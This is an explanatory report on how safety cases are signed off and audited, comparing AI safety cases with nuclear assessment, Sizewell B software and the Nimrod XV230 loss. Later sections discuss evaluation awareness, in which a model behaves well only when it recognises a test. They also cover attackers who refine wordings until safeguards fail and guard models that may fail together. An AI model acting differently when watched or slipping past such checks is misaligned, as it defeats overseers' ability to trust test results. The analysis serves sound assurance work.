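# How to judge, and audit the judgement, that an AI safety case is proven

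## What is decided when a safety case is signed off

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, for considering a system safe enough for a particular use and setting. The organisation that builds or operates the system usually writes it. A reviewer examines it, and someone with authority then decides whether the activity it covers may go ahead, such as starting a reactor, flying an aircraft or releasing an AI model to the public. The sign-off is the recorded decision. Whoever signs accepts that the safety case is adequate for that particular action, which is a narrower judgement than saying the system is safe.

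Safety cases grew out of industrial disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (*Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, 2025). The British nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Regulators of energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally checked designs against fixed product rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s cast doubt on that approach because it gave companies little reason to assess the safety of the whole system (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). Under the newer approach, a company has to explain why its system is acceptable, and the regulator judges the explanation. There is little evidence that this prevents accidents, although most practitioners think it works.

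### Claim, argument, evidence and scope

A safety case has to establish one main statement, its top-level claim, which smaller claims support. *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), gives as an example the claim that reactor fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products, in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Evidence for this claim might include engineering calculations, experiments, operating experience and data on how staff perform. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. The scope states the conditions under which the reasoning holds, including which plant and activities it covers, for how long, and on what assumptions.

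Buhl and colleagues sketched the same parts for an AI model with a trillion parameters, open to anyone with a free online account. The top-level claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk, which they define as a probability of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument, known as an inability argument, is that the model lacks the capabilities to cause serious harm, even if it tried. The evidence includes capability tests, a consultation of experts on which capabilities would be dangerous, and reports from external red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. The scope allows for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software around the model, and for some further training. Once changes exceed that allowance, the developer must write a new case. Buhl and colleagues offered this only as an illustration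 and did not claim that such a case would suffice.

### How safety cases came to AI

Two papers brought the method into the debate on advanced AI in 2024. One of them, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024), defined an AI safety case as a rationale that the probability of a catastrophe during a deployment is below an acceptable threshold, such as 0.1%. It sorted the possible arguments into four kinds and illustrated them with reasons to believe a diamond will not be stolen: the robber is an infant (inability), the robber is in jail (control), the robber simply does not steal (trustworthiness), or the head of security vouches that the diamond is safe (deference). For AI, deference means relying on the word of a credible AI adviser. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to move through the four in that order as systems grew more powerful.

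In October, Buhl and colleagues described who should write, review and receive safety cases. The UK's AI Safety Institute started a research programme on safety cases the same year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies.

Feakins and colleagues, specialists in older industries, object that AI researchers borrowed the name "safety case" but left out much of the practice. An aircraft engine is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and crash-free test flights are only part of the case. Most AI safety cases justify a finished model at the moment of release, and they warn that this can end in "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the company already wanted to do. The criticism is somewhat unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who recommended starting the case during development and updating it after release.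 But it does identify a practical difficulty for the signatory, who must rely almost entirely on the final tests if there is no record of safety decisions made during development.

### Risk, confidence and adequacy

Signing off a safety case involves three separate things that people often confuse. The first is the level of risk stated in the claim, such as 0.1% per deployment, or "no worse than a human driver" for a self-driving car. The second is confidence, which is how strongly the argument and evidence justify believing that claim. The third is whether the document demonstrates this adequately, so that a competent reader who works through it would reach the stated confidence.

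The risk claimed in a safety case is separate from how confident we can be in that claim. Suppose a developer claims that each deployment carries a catastrophe risk below 0.1%, and ten comparable deployments have passed without one. If the deployments were independent and each carried a risk *p*, the chance of ten passing without a catastrophe would be (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>, which falls to 5% only when *p* reaches about 26%. The record is therefore compatible with the claim, but also with a risk more than 200 times greater. Excluding any risk above 0.1% at the same 5% level would take about 3,000 deployments without a catastrophe.

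Whether a safety case is adequate is a separate question from whether its conclusion is true or the release causes harm. Suppose a company claims its model cannot break into a well-defended computer network. It runs fifty test attacks, all of which fail, and a manager signs the release. An auditor later finds that the test machine had no network connection, so no attack could have succeeded. The company repairs the test and repeats it, and every attack still fails. The conclusion was true and the release hurt nobody, but the original case proved nothing, because a dangerous model would have produced the same fifty failures. If the auditor had not looked, the company would have used the same test on its next, more capable model.

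An adequate case can also have a false conclusion. Buhl and colleagues point out that evidence rarely proves a claim; it gives reasons for belief that later information may override. A safety case is therefore "proven" when it is supported to the required standard. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), the international standard for assurance cases (which include safety cases), is stricter on paper. It requires a "sound" argument, one that is valid and has only true premises. But reviewers cannot inspect truth directly, and the same standard treats the truth of the top-level claim and the uncertainty about it as separate things to assess. It also allows for cases where neither can be expressed as a number.

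A system may also be safe even if no document shows that it is. Buhl and colleagues allow that someone might have good reasons to think a system is safe that can't easily be written down, though they find it hard to imagine a real example. A sound safety case may also conclude that the system is not safe enough. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the UK Ministry of Defence's safety management manual, treats that as a valid outcome. It leaves the duty holder, the person answerable for operating the equipment, to decide whether to use it anyway.

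### Standard of proof, burden of proof and criticality

The standard of proof is how strong the support for a claim must be before a decision-maker accepts it. *Defence Standard 00-56 Issue 4*, a conference paper on the Ministry of Defence's safety standard, calls the question of whether the evidence is strong enough one of the most subtle in constructing a safety argument. Courts have named standards of proof, but AI developers and regulators had no agreed standard in 2024. That year, Buhl and colleagues reported that experts already disagreed about how much assurance existing techniques gave, and expected the disagreement to grow.

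The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence falls short of the standard. The developer carries it in a safety case because the system is initially assumed to be unsafe. The burden matters most when there is little evidence either way. If testers search for a dangerous capability for a week and find nothing, the developer still has to show that a week's search would have found the capability if it existed. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI safety cases tend to present a system as safe because its developer could not find problems. A reviewer who accepts that reasoning without asking how good the search was shifts the burden to whoever suspects a problem.

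Criticality is how much harm would follow if the claim were false, and it determines how rigorous the case must be. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), by six outside reviewers of the Google DeepMind case, assesses criticality by three factors used in car engineering: the severity of the harm, the exposure to it, and how far people could still control the situation. Under the Ministry of Defence's procedure, a safety case may take a few pages for low-risk equipment, while a nuclear licence calls for extensive documentation. The same test results can therefore be enough to release a model for one use and far too little for another.

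### Why evidence about AI accumulates by degrees

No single test establishes that a general-purpose AI model is safe. Developers collect different kinds of evidence, each of which shifts belief by some amount:

- Capability tests use safe stand-ins for dangerous tasks, such as questions on biology in place of making a weapon. A failure counts for more if the developer first trained the model on human demonstrations of the task, because an untrained model may be able to do more than it shows.
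- Red-teaming reveals weaknesses that fixed tests miss. Clymer and colleagues warn that red teams will inevitably overlook some lines of attack, so the developer must argue that they are about as resourceful as real attackers.
- Interpretability research examines a model's internal workings and might one day show why it behaves well. In 2024 Buhl and colleagues thought it too early to say whether the field would yield robust evidence.
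- Deployment history shows what happened in real use. Users keep finding new ways round safeguards, however, and developers modify their models, so a good record may describe a system that has since changed.

Probability theory offers a way to combine such evidence. The odds on a claim, after a new result, equal the earlier odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio: the probability of that result if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Starting from even odds, a test with a ratio of 4 raises belief in the claim to 80%. A second test with a ratio of 4 raises it to about 94%, provided that it is independent of the first. If both tests relied on the same poor prompts, the second failure was to be expected after the first whether or not the model was dangerous. Its ratio is then close to 1, and belief stays near 80%. (The fifty attacks from the disconnected machine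 have a ratio of exactly 1.)

Most evidence about AI overlaps in this way, and nobody knows how to measure the overlap well. A model that recognises when it is being tested could behave carefully both in the capability tests and with the red team, which would weaken both kinds of evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how two team members tried a formal weighing of this kind on the tests in that case. They valued having to look at the evidence from several angles, but found the outputs "not directly useful". This was a small trial on one case, but there is still no agreed rule for combining the evidence, and most decisions end in holistic judgement, in which someone weighs all the evidence together without a fixed formula.

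### Five questions for an auditor

Readers can't check a holistic judgement by repeating it, as they could a calculation, so they depend more on its record. The international standard calls an assurance case an "auditable artefact", and a sign-off is auditable if someone who took no part in it can reconstruct the decision, check it, and say where they disagree. An auditor can ask the same five questions about a reactor, an aircraft or an AI model.

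1. Did someone fix the standard beforehand? A developer who picks the pass mark after seeing the results can always pick one that the system meets. ONR's inspectors know the pattern: among the symptoms of a poor case is an argument about reducing risk that the company has "bolted on" once the decisions are made. Where developers set their own standard, reviewers should examine the choice as well. Clymer and colleagues advise regulators to publish assessment guidelines and to turn them into hard requirements where they can. Feakins and colleagues oppose the second step, because it gives up the flexibility that is the reason for using safety cases at all.

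2. Do the reasons lead to particular evidence? The auditor should be able to start from any claim and arrive at the material that supports it. Expert judgement may form part of the trail, but the Ministry of Defence ranks it last, below arguments whose conclusion is implicit in the evidence and those that extrapolate from it. ONR lists expert judgement "without sufficient rigour and challenge" among its symptoms of trouble.

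3. Does the record include doubts and dissent? Under the ASEMS procedure, an official who rejects independent advice must give a justified argument, with evidence, for doing so. If advisers keep raising the same safety concern and the project keeps discounting it, a more senior person has to endorse the reasoning. Clymer and colleagues would go further and have outside experts write an opposing "risk case", which in effect puts the system on trial. Feakins and colleagues reply that the Ministry of Defence has already reviewed and rejected risk cases.

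4. Who signed, and what did the signature mean? The Ministry of Defence separates three acts. To agree is to accept that a document fairly represents the situation, as far as the signatory knows. To endorse it is to assert that it meets policy and good practice. Only the person who authorises it accepts responsibility. A name is of limited value if its owner did not understand the case, and Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, argue that time pressure and AI-written documents make this more likely. They propose that the decision-maker file a personal statement of understanding, backed by tests of whether he or she can explain the case, predict from it and challenge it, and that it list what he or she does not grasp. They have designed such tests but not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

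5. What would reopen the decision? The Ministry of Defence's list of triggers includes modifications, a new role or operating environment, and information from accidents. If new evidence undermines an accepted argument, the project must question the whole case and may have to withdraw the system from service. ONR also expects a full review of a nuclear facility at least every ten years, unless the operator can justify a longer interval. AI models change far faster than reactors, and for them Buhl and colleagues suggest triggers such as a new method of evading safeguards or a significant enhancement after release.

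## Nuclear power: calculated probabilities inside a regulator's judgement

Nuclear engineers can estimate from data much of what other industries have to guess. Pumps, valves and relays have failed often enough over the decades for engineers to know roughly how reliable each type is. Engineers use those figures to calculate how often a whole reactor will have an accident, which is called probabilistic safety assessment. Britain's regulator expects this calculation for every power reactor, but a good result is not enough to get permission to operate. Inspectors weigh it with other evidence and record the reasons for their judgement.

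### From a failed pump to an accident frequency

The analysts first list the initiating events, the mishaps that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of grid power. For each one, they draw an event tree, which maps what could happen next and branches wherever a safety system either works or fails. Every path ends with the reactor safe or damaged.

To find the probability at each branch of an event tree, analysts draw a fault tree, which works backwards from a system's failure to its causes. Where several causes must all occur (an AND gate), they multiply the probabilities, provided the causes are independent. Where any one cause is enough (an OR gate), they add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when the numbers are small. For the UK EPR, the reactor design for Hinkley Point C, EDF Energy used fault trees to calculate the failure probability of each system and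 event trees to calculate the frequency of core damage.

Suppose a hypothetical reactor loses its normal cooling once every ten years. The protection system then has to shut the reactor down, and it fails once in 100,000 demands. Emergency cooling also has to start, and if it doesn't, the crew must connect a backup supply, which they fail to do one time in ten. The emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which is enough, and each fails to start one time in a hundred. Both pumps draw water through a single valve, which sticks shut once in 10,000 demands.

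The fault tree for emergency cooling gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 for the loss of both pumps. Adding 0.0001 for the valve makes 0.0002. The event tree then has two paths that end in a damaged core:

| Path after the loss of normal cooling | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown fails | 0.1 × 0.00001 | 0.000001 |
| Shutdown works, emergency cooling fails, crew fails | 0.1 × 0.0002 × 0.1 | 0.000002 |
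| Total | | 0.000003 |

The answer is three accidents in a million years of operation. If the person living nearest the site has a one-in-ten chance of dying in such an accident, that person's risk is 0.3 in a million per year. A real assessment repeats the calculation for every initiating event and adds up the results. It may also calculate how much radioactive material would escape and how many people it would harm.

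### What the calculation needs

Multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities assumed that they fail independently. If one pump failure in ten instead has a cause that disables both, such as a maintenance crew putting the wrong grease in each, the probability of losing both pumps is 0.1 × 0.01 for shared causes plus 0.009 × 0.009 for coincidences. The total is about 0.0011, eleven times the earlier figure. With no change to the plant itself, the calculated accident frequency rises from 3 to about 13 in a million years, and the neighbour's risk from 0.3 to 1.3 in a million.

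Engineers call this a common cause failure. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a draft for public consultation, warns that it limits the reliability of any system built from duplicates, however many there are. A third identical pump would do almost nothing about the grease. The remedies are physical separation and diversity, meaning equipment that works on a different principle.

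The calculation also needs failure data. ONR prefers records from the plant itself, but accepts general industry figures or expert judgement if the operator justifies them. In the example, the figures for the pumps could come from thousands of recorded starts. The one-in-ten figure for the crew is an estimate of how people would behave in an emergency they have never faced, yet it affects the result just as much.

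Lastly, the analysts must know how the plant can fail, because a cause that nobody lists contributes nothing to the total. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, drew on long experience of certifying critical systems. They found that accidents to modern aircraft came from incomplete or mistaken safety requirements, and none from failing to build the system as specified. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a single faulty sensor, a mistake that better failure data would not have corrected.

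### The numerical levels and the legal duty

Nobody may operate a nuclear installation in Britain without a licence from ONR, and the standard licence requires an adequate safety case. Inspectors judge adequacy with the help of published principles. The draft of July 2026 is meant to replace ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), which ONR revised in 2020. Both editions set an upper and a lower level for each measure of risk. For accidents, the main figures in the draft are these:

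| Measure | Upper level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|
| One person's risk of death from radiation | 1 in 10,000 per year | 1 in a million per year |
| An accident that kills 100 people or more | 1 in 100,000 per year | 1 in 10 million per year |

ONR regards a risk above the upper level as unacceptable, but an old plant may keep running above it for a time if the operator has a plan to reduce the risk and shows that no improvement is reasonably practicable in the short term. Otherwise inspectors consider shutting it down. Inspectors stop looking for improvements when the risk is below the lower level, as long as the estimate is credible. The invented reactor falls below that level if its pumps fail independently and above it if they can fail from a shared cause, so the inspector has to examine the assumption of independence before relying on the total.

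None of these numbers has legal force. The law instead requires operators to reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). British courts have read this since 1949 to mean that a company may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In the example, a second valve beside the first would prevent about one accident in a million years. If an accident would cost £10 billion and the plant will run for 40 years, the benefit is worth about £400,000. A £500,000 valve would cost slightly more than that, but not grossly more, so the operator should fit it. The operator could refuse a £50 million valve. No statute fixes the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate, so people have to argue about it.

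ONR also expects a design basis analysis, which makes little use of probabilities. Engineers assume that a fault has happened, together with the worst single failure in the equipment meant to deal with it and the worst permitted maintenance outage. They then have to show that the plant still copes. The invented reactor does badly on this analysis because, if its single valve sticks, both pumps are useless and everything depends on a crew that fails one time in ten. An inspector would probably demand the second valve even if the calculated total were excellent.

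In the draft, ONR renamed its numerical "targets" as "risk indicators", to make clear that they guide inspectors' attention and are not goals for operators. It also raised some of the lower levels, including the one for an off-site dose from a design basis fault, which goes from 0.01 to 0.1 millisieverts (ONR, 2026). ONR presents this as more proportionate regulation of very low doses. In practice, an inspector would no longer seek improvements in a case that falls between the old figure and the new one.

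There is now a dispute over who should choose the levels. They derive from a public inquiry into nuclear safety, and regulators have applied them since. An independent taskforce argued in the *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) that the government, rather than individual regulators, must define what risk is tolerable. The UK Government's response in March, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026), promised an expert panel on how to interpret the framework, and ONR intends to revise its own figures once the panel has reported. The dispute matters less to an auditor, because the level is public before the operator submits the case, whoever sets it.

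### What the inspector does with a case

*Guidance on Mechanics of Assessment* (Dallas, 2022) sets out how ONR's inspectors should reach a judgement. They seldom assess a whole submission. Before reading much of it, an inspector works out what a good case for the plant should contain, because the most serious faults are often omissions, and someone who only follows the company's text will not notice them.

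The inspector then takes samples, mainly from parts that matter most for safety or that are new or uncertain. Dallas recommends the "deep thin slice", which means choosing a narrow claim and following it through every layer of references to the evidence itself. When time is short, the inspector should take fewer samples but examine each one just as thoroughly. Inspectors also visit the plant, because the equipment may differ from its description. Three or four samples are usually enough there, and the inspector normally chooses them.

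If one item in ten were faulty, four random samples would miss every fault about two times in three. The method depends on the inspector knowing where trouble is likely, and on faults sharing a cause, such as careless checking, that affects many places. Dallas assumes that faults usually share a cause, and tells inspectors who find one weakness to look for more of the same. An inspector could still miss an isolated error in an unremarkable chapter.

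Sometimes a company's engineer assures the inspector in a meeting that a point is settled, but has no document to prove it. If the whole case depends on the point, the inspector must insist on evidence. On a lesser matter the inspector may accept the assurance, for example if the speaker is competent and authorised to give it, and then records the speaker's name. Dallas wants the name recorded so that the assurance can be traced and the speaker remembers that he or she is answering for the company.

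The inspector judges whether the case is adequate by comparing it with relevant good practice, meaning methods ONR has already accepted for similar problems. The report has to state how far the case meets that practice, and a general remark that it meets "the intent" of the principles is not enough. A company may use another method if it can show that the result is as safe.

Colleagues review the inspector's report, and ONR has a separate procedure for resolving differences of professional opinion. A court or public inquiry may also examine the report years later. The inspector would then have to show that a reasonable person with suitable qualifications and experience would have carried out the same assessment. This tests how the inspector worked, so an assessment can pass even if an accident later proves its conclusion wrong.

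Inspectors rate the submission green, amber or red. Green means minor shortfalls at most, amber means a significant shortfall that may lead ONR to withhold permission, and red means a major failure for which ONR withholds permission. The rating applies to the case as the company formally submitted it, not to improvements that inspectors obtained afterwards. If a company submits a poor case that is rated amber, then reworks it under pressure and receives permission, the amber rating stays on file, so an auditor can see that the first argument was inadequate even though ONR later accepted the plant.

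The inspector responsible for the site or project draws together the specialist assessments and records the recommended decision with its justification. ONR's draft principles add an expectation that the owner of a safety case should tell the reader if artificial intelligence has substantially influenced the case's content or analysis.

### Sizewell B and the software without a failure rate

Sizewell B, on the Suffolk coast, started up in 1995 and is Britain's only pressurised water reactor. It has two emergency shutdown systems. The primary system runs on computers and has four parallel channels, any two of which can trigger a shutdown. The secondary system does not use computers.

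The four channels guard well against broken components, because a failed circuit board in one leaves the other three working. But software fails when an input triggers a mistake that has been in the program all along, not because it wears out. A mistake in shared software is present in every channel, so, like the wrong grease, it can disable all of them at once. Unlike with the grease, nobody had records of how often such a program failed, so engineers could calculate the reliability of the electronics from data, but not that of the software.

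In a written answer to Parliament in 1991 (Hansard, *Sizewell B*), the energy minister David Heathcoat-Amory said that the nuclear inspectorate would not consent to the software being used until the operator, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. The inspectorate, which later became part of ONR, had also published its requirements for the system.

Nuclear Electric and its contractors had to find other evidence:

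- Analysts studied the program text without running it, looking for errors in its logic. Ward (1993), in *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell 'B' Primary Protection System*, described this work. As the title indicates, they did it after the program had been written.
- Engineers at Nuclear Electric worked on a way to show that the code stored in the memory chips was the same as the code the analysts had studied.
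- Engineers ran the system on simulated inputs. Tooley and Stokes (1992), in *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system [at Sizewell B]*, planned these tests for the second half of 1992, on a representative set of the equipment.

The safety case still needed a number for the accident calculation. Daly and Orme (1992), in *The reliability of the Sizewell \`B´ reactor protection system*, found that both protection systems met their reliability requirements. The rate of common cause failure "assigned" to each system limited the reliability they could claim more than random breakdowns did. Engineers count pump failures, but they had to assign a rate to failures that no one had observed, and that rate looks the same in the event tree as one based on counted failures.

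Reviewers dealt with this by capping the reliability that could be claimed for software. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998), the report of a study group that advised the government on nuclear safety, gave the cap then in use as one failure in 10,000 demands. This was the best figure that reviewers thought the available methods could support. Nobody had measured software at that level, and a particular program might be far better or somewhat worse. The group wrote that recent British experience, almost certainly meaning Sizewell B, had been very expensive for "the rather modest integrity that was accepted".

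A cap on claimed reliability may mean that the design needs a second shutdown system. In the invented reactor, shutdown failed once in 100,000 demands. If reviewers accept a claim of only one failure in 10,000, that path alone contributes ten accidents in a million years, more than three times the original total for the whole plant. Adding a second shutdown system that fails once in 1,000 demands would reduce the combined failure rate to one in 10 million, but only if the two systems fail independently. Littlewood and colleagues did not believe extreme reliability claims that rested on complete independence between two software systems, even when separate teams had written the software. They suggested a very simple backup, possibly hard-wired, as the secondary system at Sizewell B was.

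The group also approved of requiring separate lines of argument, so that a mistake in one would not necessarily invalidate the whole case. Evidence of how carefully a team wrote the program might form one line and test results another. The group admitted that nobody yet knew how to combine these lines or how far they depended on one another. It asked the regulator to formally recognise confidence in a risk estimate as distinct from the risk itself, and to define an "adequate" safety case.

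Reviewers have not found a better method since. A later research report for ONR concluded that no single technique is enough to estimate software reliability accurately. In the 2026 draft, ONR still relies on good development practice and independent assessment. If an operator cannot demonstrate the reliability of one system, ONR allows the reliability claim to be spread across diverse systems.

### How much a clean test record can prove

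Testing is the most direct way to measure the reliability of software, and its limits follow from the same formula as for the ten deployments without a catastrophe, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, with *n* now the number of independent tests and *p* the chance of failure in each. To rule out a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 or worse at 99% confidence, the tester needs enough tests that a system this bad would pass them all at most 1% of the time:

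(1 − 0.001)<sup>*n*</sup> ≤ 0.01, so *n* ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(0.999) ≈ 4,603.

For 1 in 10,000 the answer is about 46,050 tests. Each tenfold increase in reliability takes ten times as many. A machine that ran one test a minute would need about a month to complete 46,050, which is feasible for a reactor project. Bloomfield and Rushby give one failure in a billion hours as an example of a requirement for critical systems. By the same reasoning, showing that a system meets that requirement would take more than 500,000 years of running without a failure. Butler and Finelli reached this conclusion in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

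If one test fails and the engineers leave the program unchanged, they need about 6,640 tests in total, with no other failures, to support the claim of 1 in 1,000. If they correct the mistake, they have changed the design and, strictly, must start counting again from zero. Littlewood and colleagues warned in their 1998 report that even a small change to software can have unlimited effects.

"99% confidence" is also easy to misread. It means that a worse system would have failed at least one test 99% of the time. It does not mean that this system is 99% likely to be good enough, which depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini included prior beliefs in the calculation in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If every value of *p* seemed equally likely at the start, the chance of another *n* passes after the first *n* is (*n*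 + 1) / (2*n* + 1), or just over one half. On this reasoning, a system that has run for a year without failing has about an even chance of getting through a second year.

### Why the calculation breaks down for an AI model

The formula assumes that the tests resemble real use. A reactor protection system reads temperatures, pressures and similar signals, and engineers can list the faults it must respond to and simulate each of them. A general-purpose AI model receives whatever its users type, and they will think of new uses after the developer has tested it. If the model passes 46,050 tasks drawn from last year's use, the result is evidence only about how it handles that kind of use.

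An AI model also receives far more demands than a protection system. A protection system might have to act once a year, so one failure in 10,000 demands means one failure in 10,000 years. At the same rate, a model that answers ten million requests a day would fail a thousand times a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are bad recipes, but not if they are instructions for making a weapon.

Attackers make the problem worse because they do not choose their requests at random. If a safeguard fails on average once in 10,000 requests, even blind guessing has about a 63% chance of succeeding within 10,000 tries. Real attackers learn from each refusal and need fewer tries. Once one attacker finds a wording that works, others can copy it, and the failure rate for that wording may be close to 100%. The average failure rate over random requests is then a poor measure of the risk.

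A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in those regardless of what it would do in real use. Then only about 460 of 4,603 passes are informative, and they rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 1,000. The developer will rarely know which 460 they were. If the model recognises every test, none of the passes is evidence of how it would behave in real use, and running more of the same tests adds no evidence.

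Scoring the tests is also less certain for an AI model than for a reactor. Anyone can see whether a reactor has shut down, but a dangerous answer may look harmless to the person or program marking it. If the marker catches only half the failures, the developer needs about twice as many tests to support the same claim. Developers also replace or adjust their models every few months, and each time they have to start counting tests again.

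The fuller method, with event and fault trees, would need data that hardly exist for AI, and people who build probabilistic risk models of AI misuse have to rely heavily on expert estimates. Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that testing a model from the outside, including by red-teaming, gives "very low confidence". They recommend putting a simpler component beside the model, as the nuclear industry did with software it could not fully trust. This component, which they call a guard, checks the model's behaviour while it runs, and engineers can demonstrate its reliability.

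This works well where a few measurements define the limits of safe operation, as temperature and pressure do for a reactor. An AI model that controls a valve could have such a guard. But nobody knows how to write a simple rule that separates dangerous answers from useful ones for a model that answers chemistry questions, so developers tend to use a second AI model as the guard. That model is just as hard to test. If its training data resemble those of the first, the two may also fail on the same questions, and multiplying their failure rates would repeat the mistake with the pumps.

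## The Nimrod aircraft: a safety case signed off in error

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and exploded. All 14 people aboard died. An independent adviser had supported the Nimrod fleet's safety case, and the Ministry of Defence had signed it off. A nuclear inspector would have picked a few of its claims and traced each one to the evidence. Nobody seems to have done that with the claims about fire.

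The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the loss for the government and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. In its summary, circulated as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he concluded that a careful safety case would have found the danger and saved the aircraft.

### How the fire started

The Nimrod was a maritime patrol aircraft derived from the Comet airliner. One Nimrod, XV230, entered service in 1969. A hot-air pipe called the cross-feed duct, which could reach 400°C, ran through a compartment in the lower fuselage next to a fuel tank. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, connected an extra air-conditioning system to it in about 1979, and added permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

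Haddon-Cave thought the fuel most probably overflowed during refuelling, or otherwise leaked from a pipe coupling. BAE Systems, the manufacturer's successor, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). Most of the wreckage disappeared, but British and American air accident specialists confirmed the main conclusions of the RAF's inquiry.

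If the fuel did overflow, the accident may have happened without any part of the aircraft failing. A valve would have released fuel as designed, and the fuel would have run back along the fuselage, seeped in and met a pipe that was supposed to be hot. *MASSC Issue 3*, the Military Aviation Authority's manual on safety cases, puts the chance that nothing failed at 50% or higher. A fault tree built only from the failure rates of parts would have missed such an accident, because someone first had to notice that fuel could get from the valve to the pipe.

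### Failures of evidence

The Ministry of Defence made safety cases compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's, and the ministry's Nimrod project team carried out the third. The work lasted from 2001 to 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. According to the manual, several claims about the compartment where the fire began were wrong:

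| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the compartment | It had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight, for air conditioning |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipes cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, some parts had none, and some of it was in poor condition |
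| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and about one a fortnight by 2006 |

Anyone who had looked inside the compartment could have corrected the first claim, and anyone who had crewed the aircraft could have corrected the second. But nobody at RAF Kinloss, where the Nimrods were based, had helped write the safety case. Very few people there knew it existed, according to *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017).

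The error about leaks is harder to excuse, because the safety case cited in-service data to support its figure. At one leak per million hours, 30 leaks a year would require 30 million flying hours a year, or about 3,400 aircraft in the air day and night. The figure may have been meant as a rate for each coupling, which would narrow the gap, since an aircraft has many couplings. Even so, the RAF's experience showed that the figure was far too optimistic, and a reviewer could have found this by comparing the leak records with the hours flown.

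### Failures of argument

Better data would not have repaired the whole case. The safety case omitted the possibility that fuel from the overflow valve, just ahead of the compartment, might get into it. The RAF already knew from experience that the valve could release fuel during refuelling and that this fuel could re-enter the fuselage further back. The false claim that there was a fire suppression system also weakened the reasoning, because a reader who thinks the aircraft can put out a fire has less reason to ask how one might start.

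BAE left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning that it had not shown them to be under control. It left 30% "unclassified", without a risk rating. Some hazards were in both groups, so at least 40% of the analysis was unfinished, and perhaps nearly 70%. For many of the open hazards, BAE did no more than vaguely recommend further work. The duct fire, hazard H73, was both open and unclassified.

The project team then had to rate the outstanding hazards itself, and it rated H73 "tolerable". Haddon-Cave found the basis for these ratings inadequate and unrealistic. According to Army Technology, the team's leader, Baber, told the inquest that an explosion in the compartment had been graded "improbable" and that a higher grade would have led to further action. The decision about H73 therefore seems to have depended on an estimate of frequency, in a safety case that badly underestimated how often fuel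 leaked.

All this rested on an assumption, which Haddon-Cave found in every organisation involved, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A long record is some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than it seems. If a fleet flies 300,000 hours without a fire of this kind, the same reasoning as for reactor software rules out only rates above one fire in 100,000 hours, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a fleet flying 10,000 hours a year would still have a fire every ten years on average. The Nimrod's record was also partly out of date, because the fleet did not have the permanent refuelling equipment for its first 20 years, and the RAF was flying ageing aircraft much harder from the late 1990s.

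### Failures of the sign-off

When BAE presented its work at handover meetings in 2004, it gave the impression that the task was complete and, Haddon-Cave found, deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. The sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session.

The project team put a relatively junior person in charge of the task, without adequate supervision. The team did not read BAE's reports carefully or follow its own safety management plan, and it never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ had not clarified its role as adviser. It sent someone poorly briefed to the critical meeting, and later signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports.

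Each organisation could therefore suppose that another had done the checking, or would do it. BAE had recommended further work on many hazards and left it to somebody else. The project team relied on BAE's account and on the apparent reassurance of QinetiQ, its independent adviser. But QinetiQ was relying on BAE's account too, so the two approvals on file were not independent. Even without knowing anything about fuel systems, a QinetiQ engineer who counted the hazards still marked "open" in the reports would have seen that the work was unfinished.

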